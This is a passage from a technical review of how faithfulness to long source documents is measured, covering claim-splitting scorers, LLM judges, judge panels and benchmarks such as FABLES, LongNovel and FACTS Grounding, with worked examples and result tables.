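Finally, a *generalisation* such as "The managers avoid confrontation" may rest on thirty scenes, each weak evidence on its own. The maximum rule keeps only the strongest scene. This is consistent with the lower scores that general sentences received in the stress test by Mujahid and colleagues. Careful human readers may also disagree about whether a generalisation is supported, because it's unclear how many exceptions it can have.

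### Four quarterly tables

Suppose a company publishes four quarterly reports. Each has a table with sales for that quarter and the one before, in millions of dollars. The claim is "Sales rose in every quarter but the third". A good classifier might return these entailment probabilities for the whole sentence and for the four claims it contains:

| Table | Whole sentence | Rose in Q1 | Rose in Q2 | Did not rise in Q3 | Rose in Q4 |
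|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1: 100 → 104 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Q2: 104 → 109 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Q3: 109 → 103 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Q4: 103 → 107 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Maximum | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Each table shows whether sales rose in only one quarter, so no table entails the sentence. The maximum score is 0.06, and the scorer rejects a true claim. It would also reject the false claim "Sales rose in every quarter", so the low score doesn't distinguish the two. Splitting the sentence into four claims, one per quarter, fixes this, but only because every table repeats the previous quarter's figure and can therefore support a claim by itself. If each table gave only its own quarter's figure, "Sales rose in Q2" would need two tables, and splitting would fail too.

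Splitting doesn't help with the claim "Sales grew over the year". A checker has to subtract the 100 in the first table from the 107 in the last, and no table has both figures. The four quarterly verdicts aren't enough either. If third-quarter sales had been 90 and fourth-quarter sales 94, the pattern would still be up, up, down, up, but sales would have ended the year 6 million below where they started.

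*VeriFin* (2026) describes a system that does this for company filings. It finds the relevant values, then turns the values, the calculation and the claim into constraints for an arithmetic solver. The system accepted none of 92 incorrect claims, while four baselines accepted between 6 and all 92. It also accepted none of a second set of 21 incorrect claims, while the baselines accepted between 4 and 21. The method suits claims that reduce to arithmetic on identifiable figures, so it can't check whether sales "recovered strongly" until someone defines that phrase.

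Giving an LLM judge all four tables in one prompt removes the structural obstacle, but the judge can still go wrong. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a fact-checking system built on a small open model on 293 claims. In the version with small evidence stores and a single search, the system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence did settle, and the judge had been given the complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge itself abstained on 15 of the 33, and the program's consistency rules overturned its verdicts on the other 18. The claims came from general fact-checking sets, so the result doesn't show how much harder it is to combine passages.

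### A false whole built from true parts

Splitting can also make a false text look true. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covers that guarantees that splitting a claim into small parts preserves its truth.

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a Llama 2 biography of Dick Hanley that said he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to an American football figure of the same name. FActScore, which splits a text into small facts and reports the share that Wikipedia supports, gave the biography 100%. Chiang and Lee proposed D-FActScore, which groups the facts that a reader would take to be about one person and checks each group against one person's page. It cut the score of a biography that merged three John Hemmings from 100% to 71%. A long source can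 easily lead to the same error, for example if it covers a parent company and a subsidiary with nearly the same name.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a benchmark called MontageLie in which only the order of events is wrong. In their example, Mike is violent, Amy leaves him, and she later goes out with John. The false version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

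The researchers started from 1,303 summaries of literary texts and television episodes. The sources averaged about 4,200 words and the summaries 259. GPT-4o-mini broke each summary into a chronological list of events, and a program shuffled the list. GPT-4o-mini then turned the shuffled list into prose, adding one event at a time as if each had happened after the last. The degree of shuffling is the share of event pairs in the wrong order. Five events make ten pairs, so swapping two neighbours gives 0.10. The researchers made four false versions of each summary this way: easy (0.80 to 0.90), medium (0.55 to 0.65), hard (0.30 to 0.40) and extreme (0.05 to 0.15). They also had every text retold with a different technique, such as a flashback, so some faithful texts tell events out of order without misleading anyone.

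Annotators checked 50 false versions at each level. They found that the meaning had changed in at least 96% and that the individual events were intact in at least 98%.

The tests covered three versions of the word-overlap measure ROUGE, ten language models as judges of the whole text, and four scorers that split it. These are AUC values out of 100 for a selection of them:

| Scorer | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
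|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 54.6 | 54.9 | 54.7 | 54.6 | 54.7 |
| SummaC, zero-shot | 51.1 | 51.7 | 52.0 | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| SummaC, learned | 56.5 | 56.0 | 55.2 | 55.7 | 55.9 |
| AlignScore | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| FActScore with GPT-4o-mini | 50.9 | 51.1 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 61.1 | 60.9 | 58.4 | 54.4 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-32B as judge | 65.8 | 65.8 | 63.1 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
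| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 68.8 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore with GPT-4o-mini | 69.1 | 68.3 | 65.8 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

No existing scorer averaged above 65. AlignScore is only two points ahead of ROUGE-2, so its advantage may come from differences in wording. GPT-4o-mini scored 64.2 when it read the whole text and 50.5 when it checked facts one at a time for FActScore. A better model would not fix the second method, because checking facts separately discards their order.

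The judges' results are less conclusive. They graded each text from 1 to 5, using a prompt that defined a consistent text as one that contains only statements the source entails. A rearranged text arguably meets that definition, so a judge that followed the instructions could fairly give it a 5. The prompt also allowed no written reasoning, and the tests included no frontier model. A current judge asked explicitly about the order of events might do much better.

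DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' reply. It separates *event facts*, which happen at some point in time, from *descriptive facts*, such as "Octopuses have three hearts". It checks each fact against the source, then asks a language model to put the correct events in order twice, once according to the source and once according to the answer. The score is

α · S_E · S_EO + (1 − α) · S_D,

where S_E and S_D are the shares of event and descriptive facts that are correct, S_EO is 1 minus the degree of shuffling between the two orders, and α is the proportion of all the facts that are events. Suppose a text has eight event facts and two descriptive ones, all correct, and the shuffling is 0.35. DoveScore gives 0.8 × 1 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.72, where FActScore gives 1. With shuffling of only 0.10, DoveScore gives 0.92, which is hard to distinguish from a faithful text with one small mistake.

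DoveScore beats the other splitting methods by more than 8 points on average, but it is only one point ahead of GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text, and slightly behind it at the extreme level. Beyond checking individual facts, DoveScore tests only their order, so it would give full marks to the Hanley biography if both dates passed the fact check and came in the right order.

### Book-length summaries and people who had read the books

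*FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024), the first large human study of faithfulness in book summaries, shows how often synthesis matters. The researchers hired 14 people who had already read recent novels for pleasure. The 26 books averaged 121,000 tokens and came out in 2023 or 2024, so the models were less likely to have seen them in training. Five models wrote 130 summaries, which GPT-4 split into 3,158 claims. The readers labelled each claim and gave reasons and quotations, and the work cost $5,200.

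The researchers then studied 205 claims that the readers had marked unfaithful. Of these, 50.2% took indirect reasoning to show false, while 36.8% conflicted directly with the text. One summary claimed that a character's mother confronts the woman who sold her daughter's manuscript. The reader objected that she never does, which no single page can show. Another claim gave the wrong reason why a man becomes a suspect. True claims were sometimes just as hard to document. One reader could have cited 20 or 30 quotations for a general statement, and another noted that a claim about style would properly require citing the whole book.

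Kim and colleagues tested automatic raters on 723 claims from seven of the books. Of these claims, 69 were unfaithful. They report F1, which combines the share of a rater's flags that are correct with the share of unfaithful claims that the rater flags. A rater that flagged every claim would score 0.17.

| Rater | Evidence it received | F1, faithful | F1, unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | None | 0.305 | 0.167 |
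| GPT-4 Turbo | Readers' quotations | 0.675 | 0.259 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Five retrieved passages | 0.779 | 0.249 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Whole book | 0.932 | 0.386 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Whole book | 0.955 | 0.582 |

People who knew the book chose the quotations, but these still did no better than retrieved passages on unfaithful claims and did worse on faithful ones. Short quotations presumably make sense to someone who remembers the story but leave out what a newcomer needs. Providing the whole book worked best, but even the best rater was unreliable on unfaithful claims.

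Those models are old, and newer ones do better on a related test. *LongNovel* (2026) asks judges whether a summary of a novel or a run of chapters contains errors, some of them planted and some that models made naturally. On sources of 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek-v4-flash reached a balanced accuracy of 0.83, GPT-5.2-chat 0.74 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.67. With only 100 summaries at that length, the 95% interval for the best result runs from 0.75 to 0.90. These figures aren't comparable with the F1 scores above, since the judges graded whole summaries and half of those were unfaithful. (A later section covers tests that pair true and false claims about novels.)

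MiniCheck's seven-billion-parameter version scored 0.50 at 16,000 tokens and 0.31 at 100,000. Its Matthews coefficient is negative at every length beyond 16,000 tokens, and the researchers attribute negative coefficients to replies without a valid score, which they counted as wrong. So the 0.31 mainly shows that a sentence checker is the wrong tool for grading a whole summary.

*LongNovel* describes judges that could not connect a series of actions or conversations to a correct general statement about them. At 100,000 tokens, when the researchers matched small pieces of each summary to parts of the novel and required every piece to pass, DeepSeek-v3's score fell from 0.67 to 0.50, while GPT-5.2-chat's barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.75. Their explanation is that more pieces mean more separate decisions, and a weaker judge gets more of them wrong.

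### Sentence structure as a warning sign

If claims that combine facts are more likely to be wrong, the structure of an answer might help locate its errors. Zhong and Litman (2025) tested this in *Discourse-Driven Evaluation* using Rhetorical Structure Theory, which divides a text into units of roughly a clause and joins them in a tree that marks which parts are central and which are supplementary. They parsed 293 summaries, of scientific papers and government reports, whose sentences already had error labels.

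Among error-free sentences, 69% contained several units joined in a tree. The share was higher among sentences that named the wrong person or thing (79%), gave a wrong circumstance such as a time or place (84%), or had faulty references such as unclear pronouns (89%). It was only 63% among sentences that linked statements wrongly, the error closest to mistakes of order and cause. So complexity is a sign of some errors but not others. Sentences with errors also tended to be less central to the summary's structure, and that difference was statistically much clearer.

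Zhong and Litman used both patterns in StructScore, which adjusts the score s that a classifier gives to each summary sentence:

s* = s^((1 + x̄ − x)(1 + αh)).

Here x measures how central the sentence is, x̄ is the average for the summary, h is the height of the sentence's own tree, and α is a tuning factor set to 1. In a summary where x̄ is 0.5, a central, one-unit sentence (x = 0.8, h = 0) that scores 0.8 rises to 0.86, while a supplementary, complex one (x = 0.2, h = 2) with the same score falls to 0.42. The adjustment lowers the scores of certain sentences without using any new evidence, so it marks down a true synthesis claim in a complex sentence just as it would a false one.

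StructScore can also split the source where its discourse tree divides, instead of every 350 words, which may keep related passages together. With MiniCheck scoring each sentence, this raised AUC from 78.7 to 85.2 on scientific papers and from 83.2 to 87.5 on government reports, but lowered it from 57.7 to 44.8 on sets of news articles. Averaged over five datasets, the gain was less than half a point, and adding the sentence adjustment turned it into a small loss. On legal summaries, AlignScore improved from 73.5 to 76.6 with the sentence adjustment but fell to 59.4 with discourse-based splitting. Anyone using StructScore on a new kind of document would have to test both parts first.

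### Training on linked facts

Another approach is to train the classifier on claims that need several facts. MiniCheck's synthetic training data already included some such claims, but Lei and colleagues found that 71% of the claims in one part of it involved a single relation. For their own checker, FactCG, they took chains of three or four linked relations from a document's graph and had GPT-4o write a claim that used the whole chain. To make an unsupported example, they had GPT-4o remove one of the relations from the document and left the claim unchanged. The labels follow from this construction, so no model has to assign them. They also added about 14,600 examples adapted from two sets of multi-step questions.

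FactCG averaged 77.2% balanced accuracy over eleven datasets, compared with 74.1% for MiniCheck, which used the same underlying model, and 75.9% for GPT-4o. The gain was about one point with each of two other underlying models. These results use a cut-off tuned separately for each dataset, which inflates the score of every trained checker in the comparison.

A higher score doesn't prove that a checker combines the facts. Lei and colleagues therefore took true claims that needed at least two sentences of evidence, deleted a necessary sentence from the document, and tested whether the checker then rejected the claim. AlignScore rejected only 18% of the claims it had accepted with the full document. The MiniCheck versions rejected 34% to 38%, and the FactCG versions 45% to 54%. Training on linked facts helped, but FactCG still accepted about half of the claims that the document no longer supported.

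FactCG also cuts the source into chunks of 400 to 550 tokens and keeps the highest score, so it can link facts only within a chunk. If Mira, Alder and France were in three different chapters, no chunk would contain enough information to work out where Acme's founder was born.

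## How LLM judges read a long source

An LLM judge avoids that limit if its context window can hold the whole source. It can still overlook a passage or combine passages wrongly, and how often it does depends on the model and on how the developer sets up the task.

### Common set-ups

In the simplest set-up, the judge receives the whole source and the whole answer in one prompt and returns one grade. A typical prompt for grading a summary of a novel starts with instructions to compare the summary with the chapters it covers and to use no outside knowledge. It then defines the grades, for example from 0 for a summary full of false statements to 5 for one with no errors. The chapters and the summary follow, and the prompt ends with instructions to give reasons and then a grade in a fixed format that a program can read.

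A single grade doesn't show which statement failed, so developers who need to know ask the judge for a verdict on each sentence. The judge still receives the whole source, but it labels each sentence of the answer as supported, unsupported, contradicted or not in need of support (a greeting, for example). A program then combines the labels into a result for the whole answer, for example by failing it if any sentence is unsupported or contradicted. The judge can give all its verdicts in one reply, or the developer can send a separate prompt for each sentence. Separate prompts make each decision simpler but repeat the source every time. For 20 sentences and a 100,000-token source, the judge processes about 2 million tokens instead of 100,000, unless the provider can store and reuse the repeated part.

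A panel combines several judges' verdicts on the same item, by vote or by averaging. This helps if the judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 75% of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right 84% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 75% of the time, though the panel costs three times as much to run as one judge.

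### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark by Jacovi and colleagues, uses a panel of LLM judges, originally Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its 1,719 tasks, half of them private, each consist of a document, a request and an instruction to answer from the document alone. Judges built on the same three models also check whether each response addresses the request. Each judge's score for a model is the percentage of responses it accepts, and the final score is the mean of the three percentages. If the judges accept 70, 64 and 76 responses out of 100, the model scores 70. This method doesn't require the judges to agree on whether a particular response was grounded.

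Jacovi and colleagues chose a prompt template for each judge by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for grounded and ungrounded responses. GPT-4o and Gemini did best with a template that asks for structured output, and Claude did best with an implicit version of the span-by-span template. With these templates, GPT-4o still labeled 32% of the ungrounded test responses as grounded, Claude 45% and Gemini 56%. At the panel's average error rates, a model whose responses are grounded 90% of the time would score about 84, and one whose responses are grounded 60% of the time would score about 71.

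The choice of statistic also affected which prompt was selected. Claude's explicit span-by-span template passed only 21% of ungrounded responses, and its balanced accuracy was 0.78, compared with 0.72 for the selected template. It scored lower on macro-F1 because it rejected 22% of grounded responses, while the selected template rejected 11%, and most responses in the test were grounded.

The second version, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, keeps the prompts and replaces the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. A model's score can therefore change between versions even if its answers don't. Most scores also have a 95% interval of about two points either way, more than the gaps between the three models just below the top.

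FACTS Grounding also tests little of what makes a long source hard. The average document is four pages long, and Jacovi and colleagues told the request writers to avoid requests that needed mathematical or logical reasoning. The benchmark still includes requests to compare or analyse information, but few would require adding up figures from several tables or drawing a conclusion from distant passages.

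### A judge without the source

Some published faithfulness scores come from judges that never received the source. Rathi, Chawla and Andreopoulos (2026), in *Re-ranking and Late Interaction Drive Retrieval Quality*, compared six ways of finding relevant papers in a collection of 463,971. Llama 3.1 8B answered 19,484 questions using the papers each method retrieved, and the larger Qwen2.5-32B rated the answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including faithfulness. The judge's prompt contained the question and the answer but none of the retrieved papers, and it named the qualities without defining them.

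This set-up cannot measure faithfulness. If an answer says that a method raised accuracy from 81% to 87%, the judge cannot check whether the paper reports those figures, so it can only rate how plausible they look.

The mean faithfulness ratings ran from 3.99 to 4.71. Answers produced with the best retrieval method, which found the right paper for more than 92% of the questions, received the highest ratings. Better retrieval need not raise faithfulness, because an answer that accurately reports the wrong paper is still faithful to the paper it was given. The ratings may partly reflect how well the answers fit the questions. In 30 cases the answering model retrieved nothing and answered from memory, and the judge accepted all 30 as genuine answers. Rathi and colleagues acknowledge the limitation, and their direct measurements of retrieval don't depend on the judge.

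### The whole source or one document at a time

Wan, Vig and colleagues tested whether a judge does better with the whole source or with one part at a time in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024). They collected eight datasets containing 1,020 summaries that people had labelled for faithfulness. The sources include news, meetings, government reports, scientific papers and short stories, and their average length ranges from 767 to 7,644 words across the datasets. Older models such as BART and PEGASUS wrote many of the summaries.

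The researchers scored summaries with GPT-4o and the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck. In one setup, they gave GPT-4o the full source. In the others, each model checked every summary sentence against each document, or against each section of a single long document. The researchers took the minimum, mean or maximum of each sentence's scores, then averaged the results over all sentences. They also ran MiniCheck in its default mode, with fixed-size chunks.

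Five of the eight datasets have sources divided into documents or sections. The other three have undivided sources, so their minimum, mean and maximum are the same, and the average over all eight datasets understates the differences between the rules. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent for all eight datasets and for the five divided ones.

| Method | MiniCheck, all eight | MiniCheck, five divided | GPT-4o, all eight | GPT-4o, five divided |
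|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole source | – | – | 64.1 | 62.1 |
| Fixed-size chunks, maximum | 59.6 | 57.9 | – | – |
| Each document, minimum | 56.5 | 51.7 | 57.8 | 52.2 |
| Each document, mean | 58.1 | 54.1 | 59.9 | 55.5 |
| Each document, maximum | 63.3 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 61.0 |

The minimum does little better than guessing on divided sources, because it requires every document to support every sentence. The maximum does much better, especially on natural divisions rather than fixed-size chunks, perhaps because a section or an article keeps related sentences together. GPT-4o with the whole source has the highest average, but it leads the maximum by less than a point. Its two results differ by 1.6 to 3.9 points even on the three datasets where the source isn't divided, so such a small lead is weak evidence that either method is better.

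The researchers then ranked the documents in GPT-4o's prompt by similarity to the summary and put the most similar ones first, in the middle or last. A sound judge should return the same verdicts regardless of order, at least for collections of separate news articles. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy changed by 2.4 to 7.8 points, depending on the dataset.

Wan and colleagues' results show that document order affects GPT-4o's verdicts, but only weakly support their conclusion that it neglects documents in the middle of the prompt. The 7.8-point change was an improvement, from 52.2 to 60.0, when the most similar news articles came first. On medical papers, all three new orders beat the original, and putting the most similar sections last worked best. Averaged over the five datasets, balanced accuracy was 62.1 in the original order, 63.3 with the most similar documents first, 61.7 with them in the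 middle and 63.1 with them last. The middle was therefore only about a point and a half worse than first or last, and one of the datasets has just 40 summaries.

Wan and colleagues recommend scoring each document separately and taking the maximum, because the result can't depend on the order of the documents. Average accuracy was less than a point lower than with the whole source scored at once, which had the highest average. The method is reasonable for summaries whose sentences each come from one document, but like any scorer that checks one passage at a time, it does poorly on sentences that combine documents. On the dataset with the longest sources, sets of ten news articles with conflicting information, GPT-4o scored 57.4 with everything in the prompt and 53.0 with the maximum. No dataset averages more than about 15 documents, so the experiment doesn't measure how many false claims would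 pass if the maximum were taken over 200 chunks.

### Summaries of up to 100,000 tokens of fiction

The sources in *LongNovel* are about ten times as long as the longest of those. They come from 29 Chinese novels and English book chapters. Sixteen annotators summarized the Chinese novels in stretches of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, with one annotator writing each summary and two others revising it. The English chapters already had human summaries. The researchers joined consecutive stretches into sources of about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 or 100,000 tokens, and had Gemini 3 Pro condense the summaries for each source into one.

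The unfaithful summaries contain either natural or planted errors. For natural errors, GPT-4o and two smaller models summarised the text, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 graded each summary with reasons, and Gemini 3 Flash decided the final label. For planted errors, three models rewrote human summaries to include one to three of eight types of error, such as a wrong name, number, cause or order of events, or an invented event. The test set has 600 summaries, half of them unfaithful, with 200 at each of the two shorter lengths and 100 at each of the two longer ones. Two annotators checked 204 of the summaries and agreed closely, but they could compare an unfaithful summary with a faithful version, while the judges had to assess each summary alone.

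The judge grades the summary from 0 to 5, and 3 or more counts as faithful. These are the balanced accuracies:

| Judge | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.755 | 0.665 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, step by step | 0.780 | 0.715 | 0.670 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.755 | 0.735 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| DeepSeek-v3, step by step | 0.735 | 0.685 | 0.620 | 0.610 |
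| DeepSeek-r1 | 0.775 | 0.735 | 0.640 | 0.680 |
| DeepSeek-r1, step by step | 0.710 | 0.680 | 0.610 | 0.670 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.740 |
| GPT-5.2-chat, step by step | 0.775 | 0.765 | 0.780 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.568 | 0.608 | 0.533 | 0.480 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 0.773 | 0.770 | 0.800 | 0.760 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.590 | 0.575 | 0.597 | 0.580 |
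| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 0.775 | 0.795 | 0.750 | 0.720 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.077 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.715 | 0.542 | 0.210 | 0.310 |

Three other open models, InternLM2.5-20B, GLM-4-9B and Qwen3-14B, stayed below 0.60 at every length.

The researchers describe a general decline with length. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score falls from 0.755 to 0.670, but the whole drop comes between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, and the score is flat after that. Its 95% interval at 100,000 tokens runs from 0.58 to 0.76, which just includes the score at 16,000. Some of the loss is probably real, because the score averages 0.67 over the 400 summaries at the three lengths above 16,000 tokens. DeepSeek-v4-flash's score rises from 0.785 to 0.830. Chance could easily explain a rise of that size, but the result is still good evidence against a large decline.

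Longer sources also came with longer summaries, from 900 words for the shortest sources to 1,500 for the longest, while the number of planted error types stayed between one and three. Judges therefore had more statements to check, and a smaller share of them were wrong, so any decline may be partly due to the longer summaries rather than the longer novels. Token counts also vary by model because each divides text, especially Chinese, differently. The 100,000-token set, for example, averages about 140,000 tokens in GPT-4o's tokenizer.

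*Step-by-step prompting* asks the judge to write out an analysis before its verdict. It raised Claude's score by 8 points at 100,000 tokens and by 5 at 32,000, but lowered it slightly at 64,000. It lowered DeepSeek-v3's score by 2 to 6 points at every length and had a similar effect on DeepSeek-r1, which already reasons before it answers. GPT-5.2-chat's score hardly changed. Most of these differences are smaller than the margins of error, and they include both gains and losses, so a developer would have to test the prompt on the particular judge.

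The *Retrieval* method matched small pieces of each summary to parts of the novel and required every piece to pass. It lowered DeepSeek-v3's score about as much at 64,000 tokens as at 100,000, but raised GPT-5.2-chat's by one or two points. Each piece is only 75 characters long, so a 1,500-word English summary contains about 120 of them. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of sound pieces and its errors were independent, it would pass only 30% of faithful summaries of that length.

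*Voting* did not help either. A panel of DeepSeek-v3, DeepSeek-r1 and Claude scored 0.68 at 100,000 tokens, no better than its best member, although three such judges with independent errors should reach about 0.75. The two DeepSeek models apparently made the same kind of mistake and outvoted Claude. There were 50 faithful and 50 unfaithful summaries, and DeepSeek-v3's score and Matthews coefficient are possible only if it judged 49 of one kind and 18 of the other correctly. The same calculation gives 49 and 19 for both DeepSeek-r1 and the panel, though it doesn't show which kind was which. A newer panel of DeepSeek-v4-flash, GPT-5.2-chat and Claude reached 0.82, but a paired test found no gain over DeepSeek-v4-flash alone.

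Fine-tuning produced the largest gains. The researchers trained open models on 5,354 examples of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, and the benefit carried over to sources three times as long: at 100,000 tokens, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B scored 0.76, compared with 0.48 before training and 0.67 for Claude. But the same procedure produced the training and test data. Trained only on the examples of natural errors, Qwen3-8B scored 0.577 at 16,000 tokens, almost the same as without training. Adding the planted errors raised its score to 0.773. The model may have learned what these planted errors look like, which would help less with natural ones.

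The scores far below 0.5 come from replies without a valid grade, which count as wrong. A judge that guessed, and gave a valid grade 60% of the time, would score 0.30. The researchers read every reply without a valid grade from the untuned Llama 3.1 8B and found that the model had either repeated itself or written a new summary instead of checking the one supplied. A missing grade is easier to handle than a wrong one, because a program can detect it and send the item to another model.

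Valid replies contained odder mistakes. Some judges flagged an error and then gave a correction identical to the original sentence. Others flagged an error but concluded that there was none, or treated a change of wording or a missing minor detail as a false statement.

### Choosing between two responses

Many judges compare two responses instead of grading one. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ContextualJudgeBench, a test of 2,000 such pairs. The judge should first prefer a response that is right to answer or right to refuse. If that doesn't decide it, the judge should choose the more faithful response, then the more complete one, then the more concise one. The judge sees each pair in both orders and gets credit only if it picks the right response both times, so guessing scores 25%. The best of the 20 judges, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%.

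That average combines very different results. On pairs that differ in faithfulness, o1 scored 84.4% for answers to questions and 59.2% for summaries. On pairs of answers that differ in conciseness, it scored 15.3%, below chance, probably because judges tend to prefer longer responses. On the faithfulness pairs, MiniCheck scored 83.2% for answers and 70.4% for summaries, the best result on summaries. The comparison suits a classifier because the response with the higher probability wins, so nobody has to choose a cut-off. The sources are also short, averaging 414 tokens for the questions and 1,754 for the summaries.

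Xu and colleagues found that judges' accuracy fell as sources and responses got longer, and that response length mattered more. The kind of task may account for part of the effect of response length. The question-answering pairs that test conciseness have responses about twice as long as average, and judges did badly on them for other reasons.

Panels of three judges rarely beat their best member here too, and taking ten verdicts from the same judge made little difference. The judges agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. The scoring method also lowered the panels' scores, because it counted a verdict that changed with the order of the responses as a tie, and a panel without a clear winner as wrong.

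Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested LLM judges on long answers rather than long sources. Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, has 1,944 items with expert judgements. The texts to be judged average 9,250 tokens and include research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing and medical reviews. Most items concern overall quality, so the results bear on faithfulness only indirectly. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with reference material for comparison, averaged 67.4% accuracy.

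Judging accuracy fell as texts got longer on three of the six datasets, peaked at moderate lengths on a fourth, and showed no steady decline on the other two. In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field when the orientation of a molecule is uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long but gave the uncertain orientation only a few sentences. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human annotators scored it 5.87.

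The order of the two texts had a strong effect. Chen and colleagues counted how often a judge chose the same position, first or second, after they swapped the texts. A judge choosing at random would do this half the time. On creative writing the rate was 11% for Kimi-K2.6, 46% for GPT-5.2 and 62% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model that did best on the novels. Its success at finding false statements in one summary evidently didn't carry over to comparing two stories. Chen and colleagues also counted it as an error when a judge refused sensitive legal material or ran out of context because the prompt included references and grading criteria.

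### Recent judges on long inputs

In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested newer judges on 243 pairs from LongRewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses to a long input. Some of the judges are *decision models*, which return a probability for each option without writing text. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing scores 50. The columns by length cover the 216 pairs that fit within the length limit of Kev-4B, the smallest decision model, and the last column covers all 243.

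| Judge | 4,000 tokens (59 pairs) | 8,000 (59) | 16,000 (48) | 32,000 (41) | 64,000 (9) | All 243 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 84.7 | 84.7 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.8 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 83.1 | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.5 | 88.9 | 81.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 58.5 | 55.6 | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 79.7 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 73.2 | 66.7 | 71.8 |
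| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 78.0 | 66.1 | 66.7 | 61.0 | 77.8 | 70.8 |
| Kev-4B (decision model) | 78.0 | 59.3 | 56.2 | 56.1 | 44.4 | 55.6 |

GPT-5.6 shows no clear decline up to 32,000 tokens. Haiku 5.5 drops at 32,000, and Kev-4B loses almost 20 points between 4,000 and 8,000. The nine pairs at 64,000 tokens are too few to show a trend, since each is worth 11 points. Two other decision models accept at most 32,000 tokens and scored about 46% overall, because every pair that was too long for them counted as wrong. They scored 70% and 74% on the rest.

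The best judge on short inputs isn't necessarily the best on long ones. On JudgeBench, a test of short responses with verifiable answers, Opus 5.5 scored 94.7% and GPT-5.6 with reasoning scored 93.1%. On LongRewardBench, Opus scored 11 points lower than GPT-5.6. The tests differ in subject as well as length, and LongRewardBench measures preference across seven kinds of task, so the gap may not reflect how well the models judge faithfulness.

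The strongest judges are now barely sensitive to the order of the responses, at least on short texts. Swapping the two responses in JudgeBench changed 1.4% of verdicts for GPT-5.6 with reasoning, 2.6% for Opus 5.5 and 29% for Haiku 5.5. Subramanian ran GPT-5.6 and Opus in only one order on the long inputs, so it isn't known whether they are as consistent there. Chen and colleagues found high rates of order sensitivity in other 2026 models, which is a reason to test both orders.

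The best judges therefore no longer typically lose accuracy steadily as the source gets longer, though small and cheap ones still do. Strong models still have a substantial error rate at every length. In *LongNovel*, no judge scored above 0.785 even at 16,000 tokens, and DeepSeek-v4-flash, the best at 100,000, misjudged about one summary in six.

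## Why scores bunch at the top or at the ends of the scale

Faithfulness scores rarely spread across the whole scale. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had nine language models grade one another's answers and summaries on six qualities, including faithfulness, and most of the average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0. Entailment classifiers instead produce scores mostly near 0 or 1.

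Scores may bunch at the top because the judge is too lenient or because the answers are faithful. The judge may also give certain numbers more often than others, whatever they stand for. Scores may bunch at the ends because the scorer's probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that they add nothing to a plain yes or no. Several of these causes can operate at once, and fixing one usually doesn't fix the others.

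### Answers that really are faithful

If the source supports 95% of a system's claims, a perfect scorer will report an average of 0.95. The human annotators in *Play Favorites* saw little difference in faithfulness among the nine models, so the similar scores were at least partly right. But a lenient judge grading bad answers can also report 0.95, so researchers need human labels or deliberately planted errors to tell whether a high score is accurate.

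The number of claims also limits the scores an answer can get. If the score is the share of supported claims, an answer with three claims can score only 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. The table assumes that the scorer makes no errors and that the source has a 95% chance of supporting each claim, independent of the others.

| Claims in the answer | Possible scores | Answers that score exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|
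| 1 | 2 | 95% |
| 3 | 4 | 86% |
| 10 | 11 | 60% |
| 20 | 21 | 36% |

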